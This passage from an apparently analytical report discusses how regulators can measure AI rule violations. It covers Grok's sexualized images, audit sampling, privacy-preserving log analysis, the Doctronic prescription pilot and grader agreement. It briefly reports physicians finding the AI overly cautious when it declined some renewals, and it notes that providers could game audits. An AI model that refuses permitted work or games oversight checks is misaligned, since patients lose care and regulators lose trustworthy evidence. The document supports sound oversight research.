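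Part of that difference arises because the Times counted only images of women, while CCDH counted everyone. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with someone in minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualized images, about 53% of all its images were sexualized images of women, so leaving out men would account for roughly half of the 24-point gap. The rest probably arises because CCDH used a broad definition, which includes any photorealistic person in swimwear, and the Times chose to estimate conservatively.

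Sample size explains almost none of it. With 20,000 random images, sampling error moves CCDH's 65% by about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images in the total. Mistakes by the AI tool could shift the total about ten times as much. CCDH reports the tool's accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the tool flagged. With that score, the true total could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million, depending on whether the tool more often flagged images wrongly or missed sexualized ones. The Times's sample of 525,000 images would have even less sampling error if it were random, but the article doesn't describe it as random.

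CCDH's figure for children rests on a much smaller count of 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children. Its published totals imply that Grok made about 4.62 million images in the period, so each image in the sample represents 231. Multiplying 101 by 231 gives about 23,300. The standard error of a count of 101 is about √101, or 10 images, so a range of two standard errors either way is 81 to 121. The 95% range for the total is therefore roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

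This range accounts only for sampling error. Reviewers confirmed that each person was clearly under 18, which should have removed most false positives, but they couldn't recover images that the AI-assisted search had missed. Bouchaud checked by hand the images that Gemini had marked as showing someone 18 or younger and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but the earlier dates and different criteria might.

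People tend to drop the qualifications from such estimates when they repeat them. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's category is broader than the legal one because it includes children in swimwear.

CCDH's 3 million is not an estimate of illegal images either, because CCDH didn't collect the prompts or the original photographs. Its total may include images that people made of themselves, images of people who don't exist and edits of photographs that were already sexualized. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, an AI detection company, identified roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the images it observed on 31 December, while CCDH's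 average was 190 sexualized images a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it is unclear how much of Grok's output it observed, so the two figures can't show what share of the images lacked consent. A regulator enforcing a rule about consent would need the prompts and originals as well as the outputs.

### What samples of public posts left out

All three samples consisted of images that Grok had posted on X. Users could also generate images privately in Grok's separate app and on its website, which X's later restrictions didn't cover. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok could produce far more explicit images there, including full nudity and sexual acts. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to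 13. These findings show that such images existed, but estimating how common they were would require xAI's logs.

Leaving out the app also makes the improvement on X hard to interpret. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. Safeguards may have caused the drop, as AI Forensics suggests, but the group of users had also changed. Some of those who lost access may have moved to the app, and a public sample can't distinguish them from users who stopped.

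The timing of collection also matters, because posts disappear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the child images in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. A researcher who started collecting posts that day could have concluded that the problem was about a third of its actual size.

Collecting public posts can also be legally risky. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when the Times published its article.

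### Where the Grok cases stand

Neither the British nor the EU investigation has publicly relied on these estimates. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026, ten days before CCDH and the Times published. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives "widespread reports" as the reason. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside questions about protecting children from pornography and narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The case remains open, and Ofcom has not issued the provisional notice that would set out its evidence. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

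Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as new research begins, describes the regulator's own tests of X and of Grok on X in February and March 2026, using accounts it managed. For later checks on a small number of platforms, Ofcom plans to use accounts that nobody can trace to it where necessary. This is a sensible precaution because a provider might treat an auditor differently from other users. Tests like these can show that a safeguard fails, but they have the same weakness when used to measure how often it fails for the public.

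The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The estimates were public by then, but the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) doesn't cite them. The case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report beforehand. On 3 December, Vergnolle wrote that the investigation was still undecided and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

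The legal question in both cases is whether X did enough, so no particular share of images would settle it. A large total can still help show that the risk was serious. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) referred to millions of scam advertisements with billions of impressions. The alleged breach lay in Meta's risk assessment and weak countermeasures, and the Commission used the numbers to show the consequences.

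*Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the commissioner announced the violation in June and considered the company's changes insufficient.

### Legal powers to demand outputs

Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, the largest platforms must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how differently platforms responded to requests from the research group AlgorithmWatch, which wanted to find ads and accounts promoting "nudify" apps. Apple's and Google's app stores made access fairly easy, while Meta attached burdensome conditions. X refused, saying the group hadn't shown a link to systemic risks in the EU, and it had given other researchers the same answer word for word.

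The Commission has tried to enforce this duty. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, which eucrim says included failing to give researchers effective access to public data. It had reached similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October, according to ASIL. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July. X is nonetheless asking an EU court to annul the fine, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X. A researcher who asked X for data in June 2025 might have waited more than a year to get anything useful.

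Getting private outputs requires stronger legal powers. The DSA lets approved researchers apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, and it lets the Commission demand information, inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms. These powers could be used to get logs of what Grok did on X. Whether they also cover the separate Grok app depends on what counts as part of the platform. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. Ofcom can fine companies that don't answer its requests accurately, completely and on time, but according to Digital Policy Alert, it decided in February 2026 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case.

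The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission's rules for these audits cover sampling. The auditor must choose a sample size and method that keep the risk of a wrong conclusion low. The sample must reflect changes in the service during the year, differences due to personalization and, where relevant, groups such as children and minorities. A random sample of outputs, with extra sampling for small groups, would fit these rules well. But the rules set no minimum sample size or permitted violation rate, so two auditors could both follow them and still examine very different amounts of evidence.

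The EU's AI Act offers two kinds of access. If the documents from a provider of a general-purpose model don't settle whether it complies, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, the Commission can run its own evaluations through a technical interface and can ask for the source code. This gives the Commission answers to its own test questions, with the limits described above. High-risk systems, which would include only some medical chatbots, must record events automatically. Providers must keep those logs for at least six months and give authorities access on a reasoned request. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act doesn't say that the logs must contain the full text of conversations. A provider could perhaps comply with a log that shows when the chatbot answered but not what it advised.

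### Analysing logs without exposing users

Random sampling already exposes far fewer people than a general search of the logs. If reviewers read 1,000 of the health chatbot's 10 million monthly conversations, a user with two or three conversations that month has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of having one read.

The regulator can reduce the exposure further by leaving the conversations on the provider's servers. It could send its grading software there to judge a random sample, and take away only the number of violations. The regulator would then need some assurance that the provider had run the right software on the right conversations, because a provider could game the audit by changing either.

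Anthropic has built a system along these lines for studying its own logs, described in *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024). A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the descriptions of the remaining groups for private information. Analysts see the descriptions and sizes of the groups instead of the conversations. An auditor could use this system to study the context mix, for example by learning what share of conversations concerned medicines, without reading any of them. The system is less suited to finding violations, because a summary may omit the sentence that broke the rule, and discarding small groups may remove the rare failures that the regulator is looking for.

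Even a count can reveal something about a person if someone compares it with a nearly identical count. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that the published number would be almost as likely whether or not any one person's conversation was in the sample. For a count where each person contributes at most one conversation, a common setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. In a sample of 1,000 with 18 violations, the sampling error is about 4.2 violations. Because the two errors are independent, they combine to √(4.2² + 1.4²), or about 4.4, so the noise increases the total error by roughly 5%. The increase would be proportionally much larger for a small group in which the auditor expected to find only one or two violations.

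People still have to read some conversations in full, at least to check the software's judgments and to let the provider contest them. Redaction protects users but can remove details a reviewer needs. For example, a reviewer may need to know about the user's age, kidney disease and other medicines to judge whether advice to halve a dose was a minor lapse or a dangerous one, but those details together could identify the user. The regulator could instead let a few reviewers read the unredacted text on the provider's premises, where they could record a verdict but not copy the text.

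## Choosing the sample and its size

A regulator with access to the health chatbot's conversations still has to decide how many to read and how to pick them. The audit described earlier used 1,000 conversations, each with the same chance of selection. At that size, it would miss more than half of the providers whose true violation rate is one and a half times the tolerance. The regulator can catch more of them by reading more conversations or picking them more carefully.

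### Why a bigger service hardly needs a bigger sample

A service with ten times the traffic doesn't need a sample ten times as large. If 1% of a service's conversations contain a violation, each conversation drawn at random has a 1% chance of containing one, whether the service has 100,000 conversations a month or a billion. How much chance affects the result depends mainly on how many conversations the regulator draws. The total matters noticeably only when the regulator reads a large part of it, because no conversation is drawn twice and fewer are left unread.

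The formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, shows both effects:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here p is the true violation rate, n is the number of conversations in the sample and N is the number in the population. For a sample of 1,000 from 10 million, the second factor is 0.99995, so the regulator can ignore it.

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. To estimate a rate to within a margin d, the regulator therefore needs n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² conversations, before any adjustment for the size of the population. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.25 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.0025², or about 6,100. The adjustment makes a difference only for small services:

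| Conversations in the month | Sample needed | Share of conversations read |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,783 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 5,736 | 5.7% |
| 1 million | 6,048 | 0.6% |
| 10 million | 6,081 | 0.06% |
| 1 billion | 6,085 | 0.0006% |

This is convenient for regulating the largest services but awkward for small ones. Reviewers would have to read more than a third of the conversations at a start-up with 10,000 a month, about 60% as many as they would read for a company a thousand times its size. The regulator could pool several months of a small provider's conversations or accept a less precise estimate.

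### Testing a rate against the tolerance

A regulator that only wants to know whether the chatbot exceeds its 1% tolerance may need far fewer than 6,100 conversations. It has to choose a higher rate that it wants to be fairly sure of catching, such as 2%. Power is the chance that the audit finds a breach when the true rate is at that higher level. If p₀ is the tolerance and p₁ is the higher rate, the sample size is approximately:

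n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits false findings to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a power of 90%. With rates of 1% and 2%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.164 and 0.179. Their sum divided by 0.01 is 34.3, and squaring gives a sample of about 1,200 conversations. The formula approximates the number of violations with a bell curve. An exact calculation gives about 1,240 conversations, with a breach found if 19 or more contain violations.

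The required sample grows quickly as the higher rate approaches the tolerance:

| True rate the regulator wants to catch | Approximate sample needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 370 |
| 2% | 1,200 |
| 1.5% | 4,100 |
| 1.25% | 15,000 |
| 1.1% | 88,000 |

If the tolerance is 1% and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each conversation, detecting a true rate of 2% takes 200 hours of reading, and detecting 1.1% takes nearly 15,000. No affordable sample will reliably catch a provider just above the tolerance, so in practice the regulator decides how far above it a provider must be before an audit is likely to catch it. A regulator that cannot accept a true rate of 2% might do better to lower the tolerance to 0.5% than to pay for a huge sample.

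Companies could use the same calculation to supervise their own systems. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) propose that an AI system's irreversible actions wait for a person's approval, that reversible actions of moderate risk go ahead and join a queue for review, and that people review only a sample of some other actions. The company would make this sample large enough to detect a specified deviation at a specified confidence. In one of their examples, a rebuilt document index raises a chatbot's rate of made-up answers from 4% to 9%. With the error levels used above, detecting a rise that large takes only about 190 answers.

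### Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily

A random sample of 1,200 conversations from a chatbot with a 1% violation rate contains only about 12 violations. Stratified sampling can make better use of the reviewers' time. The regulator divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and chooses a sampling rate for each.

Suppose an automatic filter flags 2% of the chatbot's conversations as suspicious. Of these, 30% break the rule, compared with 0.4% of the rest. The overall violation rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4%, or 0.99%. A simple random sample of 1,200 would include about 24 flagged conversations, and the estimated violation rate would have a standard error of 0.29 percentage points.

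The estimate is most precise when each stratum's share of the sample is proportional to its share of the population times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). This product is 0.02 × 0.458, or 0.0092, for flagged conversations and 0.98 × 0.063, or 0.0619, for the rest. Flagged conversations should therefore make up about 13% of the sample, or 155 of the 1,200. The standard error is then (0.0092 + 0.0619) / √1,200, or 0.21 percentage points. Without the filter, a simple random sample would need about 2,340 conversations, nearly twice as many, to be as precise.

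The regulator then has to correct for sampling flagged conversations at a higher rate than the others. This sample would typically contain about 47 violations among the 155 flagged conversations and four among the other 1,045. Dividing these 51 violations by the 1,200 conversations would give a violation rate of 4.3%, more than four times the true rate. To avoid this, the regulator weights each conversation by one divided by its probability of selection. Each flagged conversation in the sample then represents about 1,290 in the population, and each of the others represents about 9,380. The weighted total is about 98,000 violations, or 0.98% of the 10 million conversations.

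Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the four violations that the filter missed. One more missed violation would raise the estimate by 0.09 percentage points, while one more flagged violation would raise it by only 0.01. If the filter were better, so that 45% of the flagged conversations broke the rule and only 0.1% of the rest did, the same 1,200 conversations would give an estimate as precise as a simple random sample of about 7,000.

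The filter's mistakes do not bias the estimate as long as every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the regulator read only flagged conversations, it would miss about 39,000 of the month's 99,000 violations and could not estimate how many it had missed. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, warn that large audits will need automated filtering to select the data in scope, which creates more room for error. That danger is much smaller when the filter only sets the sampling rate than when it excludes conversations from review.

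The regulator also has to guess the violation rate in each stratum, perhaps from the previous audit, before it can divide the sample among the strata. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Stratifying can also ensure that the sample includes enough conversations from a small group of users, with the drawback described earlier.

### Several conversations from one user

The formulas so far assume that each conversation is independent evidence. Conversations from the same user often aren't independent, because someone who asks about the same medicine every week may get the same bad advice each time. A reviewer therefore learns less about the chatbot from that person's fifth conversation than from a conversation with someone new.

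Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The number of conversations sampled from each user is m, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the conversations from one user are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if they all have the same result. Suppose the regulator picks 300 users at random and reads four conversations from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1.9, so the 1,200 conversations give about as much information as 630 conversations that each come from a different user.

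A regulator that ignored this would believe it made false findings against at most 5% of providers exactly at the tolerance, when the true figure would be about 12%. A provider's lawyers could reasonably ask how many users were in the sample.

With 10 million conversations from 4 million users, a random sample of 1,200 conversations would rarely include two from the same person, unless a few users were extremely active. Related results become a problem when the regulator picks users and reads everything they wrote, or counts each answer in an eight-answer conversation as a separate result. Picking whole users can still make sense if the rule concerns harm that builds up over several conversations. The regulator should then count each user as one observation when it calculates the confidence bound.

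### Stopping when the evidence is clear

If the first 60 conversations contain ten violations, reading another 1,140 is a poor use of reviewers' time. But the regulator can't recalculate an ordinary 95% confidence bound after every batch and stop once the bound exceeds the tolerance, because each recalculation adds another chance of a false finding. With ten equally spaced checks, the rate of false findings would be about three times the intended 5%.

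Sequential tests account for repeated checking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War, while working on problems such as inspecting military supplies. His test keeps a running score of how much better one violation rate explains the results than another.

To tell a violation rate of 1% from one of 2%, the regulator keeps a running score, adding ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, for each conversation with a violation and subtracting 0.0102 for each one without. It finds a breach if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, and closes the audit without a finding if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. These limits give roughly the same error levels as the fixed sample of 1,200. Five violations in the first 61 conversations would be enough to find a breach. If the first 222 conversations contained no violations, the audit would end in the provider's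 favour.

On average, this test takes about 640 conversations if the true rate is 1% and 610 if it is 2%, or about half the fixed sample. It takes more when the true rate is between the two, averaging about 925 near 1.4%, and a single audit can take more than 1,200. The regulator would need to announce in advance a maximum sample and what happens if the score is still between the limits at that maximum.

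Stopping early also distorts the estimated rate, because an audit that stops for a breach usually stops just after an unlucky run of violations. An audit that stopped at its eighth violation, after 268 conversations, would give an estimated rate of 3%. But if the true rate were 2%, a sample of 268 conversations would still contain eight or more violations about one time in six. If the penalty depends on how high the violation rate is, the regulator should use an estimate designed for sequential tests or draw a new sample to measure the rate.

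### Random and targeted tax audits

Tax authorities have long had to choose between finding violations and measuring them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most audits by risk, using computer scores and other signs of misreporting to find returns where an audit is likely to change the tax due. This brings in more money than auditing at random and burdens fewer honest taxpayers.

Risk-selected audits are a poor basis for estimating the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The audited returns are more suspicious than average, so applying their error rate to everyone would overstate evasion. The IRS also can't assume that the other returns are honest, because its risk scores may miss some kinds of evasion. Likewise, applying the 30% violation rate among the chatbot's flagged conversations to all 10 million would overstate violations.

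The IRS therefore also runs the National Research Program, which audits a stratified random sample of returns. From tax year 2006, it sampled roughly 13,000 individual returns a year and weighted the results to represent all filers. The IRS bases much of its tax gap estimate, which was $696 billion for tax year 2022, on these audits. It also uses the audit data to improve its risk scores, because the audits reveal evasion on returns that would not have been selected using the existing scores.

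Random audits use auditors' time on returns that a risk score would rightly have skipped, and they make many honest taxpayers produce their records. The IRS ended an earlier programme of random audits after tax year 1988 because its line-by-line checks of returns were too intrusive. Without random audits, the agency had to rely on increasingly old data until the National Research Program began with tax year 2001.

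Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could both collect revenue and estimate misreporting across the population. They treated the choice of returns as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and learns the results only of the ones chosen. An agency that always audits the returns with the highest predicted misreporting may collect a lot of money, but it gets no evidence about the returns for which its model wrongly predicts little misreporting.

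Their method sorts returns into bins by predicted misreporting and samples the higher bins more heavily, while giving every return some chance of selection. The agency then weights each audited return by one divided by its probability of selection, as in the chatbot example. In tests on data from the National Research Program, the method found about as much misreported tax as the alternatives tested and gave an unbiased estimate for the whole population.

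An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the agency gives apparently safe returns very little chance of selection, each one it audits gets a very large weight, and one unexpected result can change the estimated total substantially. The agency therefore has to decide how much revenue to give up for a more precise estimate. The chatbot regulator has an easier choice, because its best split for measuring the rate also finds about 51 violations instead of 12. It could investigate those violations individually while using the whole sample for the estimate.

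### Reading less after good results

A regulator that audits every month can adjust each audit based on the provider's record. Factories have done this for decades with acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch of goods and accepts the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of defects.

The international standard ISO 2859-1 tabulates sampling plans. For a batch of 501 to 1,200 items and a quality limit of 1% defective, the usual plan is for the buyer to inspect 80 items and accept the batch if no more than two are defective. Under tightened inspection, the buyer still inspects 80 items but accepts the batch only if no more than one is defective. Under reduced inspection, the buyer inspects only 32.

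| True share defective | Chance of acceptance under normal inspection | Chance of acceptance under tightened inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 81% |
| 3% | 57% | 30% |

Normal inspection rarely rejects a batch from a good supplier, but it accepts more than half the batches from a supplier with three times the permitted defects. The standard compensates by adjusting inspection to the supplier's record. If two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, the buyer moves to tightened inspection and returns to normal only after five consecutive batches pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting the goods until the supplier fixes the problem. A supplier with a long run of good results and steady production can qualify for reduced inspection, which ends as soon as a batch fails.

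The chatbot's regulator could treat each month's conversations as a batch. Users would already have read the advice, so the regulator couldn't send a bad batch back, but it could adjust how many conversations it reads. For example, it might normally read 1,240 a month, cut this to 400 after ten months without a finding, and return to 1,240 after a poor result or a change of model.

Copying the standard's tightened inspection would be harder to defend. If the regulator kept reading 1,240 conversations but lowered the number of violations needed for a finding from 19 to 16, nearly one in five providers with a true rate of exactly 1% would face a false finding. The regulator may then fine a company that obeyed the rule, which is a more serious error than a buyer rejecting good parts and having to reorder. The regulator would do better to keep the same standard of proof and read more conversations.

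### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has adopted a plan to reduce inspection of an AI system. Its pilot allows AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 192 drugs. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, notes that the pilot has since dropped one.

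The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, and the company agrees to have physicians review the AI's decisions in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
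|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Two press accounts of the later phases differ from the agreement. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* describes the phase-three reviews as a random sample, but the agreement specifies only "a structured sampling approach". Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

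Starting with full review makes sense, because nobody can choose a suitable sample size without some idea of how often the AI makes mistakes. But phase three fixes the percentage of renewals reviewed instead of the number, so it gives the weakest evidence while the service is small. If the AI issued 400 renewals a month, physicians would review 5%, or 20. Even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 40,000 renewals a month, they would review 2,000, and finding no mistakes would lower that limit to about 0.15%.

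The phases also depend on the number of patients, not on the results. The agreement names measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no level that the AI must reach before the reviews become lighter. ISO 2859-1, by contrast, makes reduced inspection depend on a run of good batches. Utah can still end the agreement at any time for any reason. The monthly reports must also include redacted excerpts from a random sample of the AI's successes and failures, so the state sees some cases for itself.

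The published results come from phase one. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered the AI overly cautious in the rest.

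These figures rest on few cases. Even if they covered 250 patients with one request each, the 91% would come from about 180 recommendations, and the 95% confidence interval would be about 87% to 95%. Counting a renewal as appropriate when either physician approves it can only raise the agreement rate. The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note written about three months into the pilot, reported that the state had heard of no serious safety incidents.

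The move to sampling has taken longer than patient numbers might suggest. In April 2026, after the state's medical licensing board called for suspending the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) stressed that physicians were still approving every renewal in advance. Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began.

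*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported on 8 October that Utah had nonetheless added three pilots to the programme, including one in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments. A day later, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic's pilot among the state's. Doctronic's agreement was due to expire later that month unless the state granted the one permitted extension of up to 12 months.

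## Judging whether a sampled output breaks the rule

Once the regulator has drawn its sample, a grader, either a person or a model, reads each conversation and decides whether it breaks the dose rule. The calculations so far did not account for grader mistakes. When only one conversation in a hundred contains a violation, wrongly flagging 2% of harmless conversations can make a compliant provider look like a serious offender.

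### Turning the rule into a grading guide

Some rules take almost no judgment to check. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested purchasing chatbots on a rule requiring them to use suppliers with an environmental certificate. A grader only had to check whether the chosen supplier had one.

The dose rule is harder, because graders could disagree about what counts as advice and what counts as changing a dose. A grading guide settles such questions in advance, mostly through definitions and examples close to the line:

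| What the chatbot tells the user | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the tablet until the dizziness stops | Violation | It recommends a new dose and mentions no clinician |
| Ask a pharmacist about halving the tablet | No violation | It leaves the decision to a clinician |
| Many people halve it, but it's up to you | Violation | It suggests a specific change, even though the user decides |
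| Take the missed tablet now, as the leaflet says | No violation | It follows the existing instructions |

OpenAI wrote guides of this kind, which it calls taxonomies, to describe good and bad answers in conversations about mental health. Expert clinicians still agreed with each other on only 71–77% of answers, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

A regulator also needs a reference set of conversations with verdicts it trusts, so that it can test graders. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists label such a set for the image-sharing platform. When Pinterest changes a rule, the specialists relabel the same items under the new wording, which shows how many verdicts change because of the wording alone. A regulator that did this could avoid attributing a rise in violations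 to the chatbot when stricter wording caused it.

### Measuring agreement between graders

The share of items on which two graders agree can be misleading when violations are rare. Two graders who each flagged 1% of conversations at random would agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), people and a panel of three models judged 30 runs of AI agents for rule violations and agreed on 24, or 80%. But the panel found only one of the five violations that the people found, and it flagged two runs that the people had passed. Given how often each side flagged a run, they would have agreed on about 76.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.767) / (1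 − 0.767), or 0.14.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. When nearly every item is harmless, a few disagreements can push it to zero even though the graders almost always agree. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a model grader with a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation by coding agents and about zero for two rare kinds. A regulator therefore also needs a grader's sensitivity, the share of real violations it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs it passes. If the people's verdicts were correct, the panel had a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 92% in the 30 runs.

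Other recent comparisons are more favourable to model graders. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied physicians' verdicts on health chatbots' answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers undesirable behaviour by chatbots, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) covers unsafe answers.

| Source | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|
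| Borgohain and Mariathas | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% (κ = 0.76) | 86.7% (κ = 0.71) |
| *Chain of Risk* | κ = 0.68 | κ = 0.74 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | 90% (κ = 0.52) | 80% (κ = 0.14) |

In the first three rows, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models are accurate enough for an audit. The figures in *Chain of Risk* come from a balanced sample of 80 examples. If half of those were safe, the sample is far too small to distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 99.9%, a difference that can change the result of an audit.

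Graders can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), three versions of the instructions for one model grader produced similar labels, with an average kappa of 0.75, but the final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of 105 responses. Adding more versions of the same grader would not have revealed the disagreement with the human rater.

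### Ambiguous cases

Replacing unusually strict or lenient reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases and 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds that graders disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Graders may therefore agree more often if they can see the whole conversation, which is another reason to be careful about redacting it. The improvement would probably be modest, since missing context and unclear wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

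The usual remedy is to have two people grade each conversation separately and a third settle any split. The guide can also allow a verdict of "ambiguous". In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave this option to three models that judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The questions forced a choice between competing values, so they were harder than ordinary traffic. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the rules. A regulator can use such splits to find the parts of its guide that need rewriting.

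The regulator still has to decide how to count ambiguous conversations. If a sample of 1,000 contains 12 clear violations and eight ambiguous cases, the estimated violation rate is 1.2% without the ambiguous cases and 2.0% with them. Only the second count reaches the 16 violations needed for a finding. A sensible approach is to count ambiguous cases against the party with the burden of proof, so they would count as harmless when the regulator is trying to prove a breach and as violations when the provider is trying to prove compliance. The regulator should announce its choice before it draws the sample and save any improvements to the guide for the next audit.

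### Small errors and rare violations

Suppose the chatbot's true violation rate is exactly 1%, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Of the month's 10 million conversations, 100,000 contain violations, and the grader would flag 90,000 of them. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the 9.9 million harmless conversations, or 198,000. The measured rate would be 288,000 out of 10 million, or 2.88%. A provider exactly at the limit would appear to have almost three times the allowed rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

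This grader would make the earlier audit almost useless. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 29 flagged conversations, so the audit would find the provider in breach more than 99% of the time. Even if the chatbot never broke the rule, its measured rate would be 2%, and about 85% of audits would wrongly find its provider in breach.

False flags matter more than missed violations because harmless conversations far outnumber violations. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the measured rate by a tenth, whatever the true rate is, but wrongly flagging a fixed share of harmless conversations inflates the measured rate by a larger proportion as violations get rarer. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes Pinterest's system, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of all flags wrong if the true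 rate were 0.1%. Pinterest therefore tunes its model grader mainly to avoid false positives.

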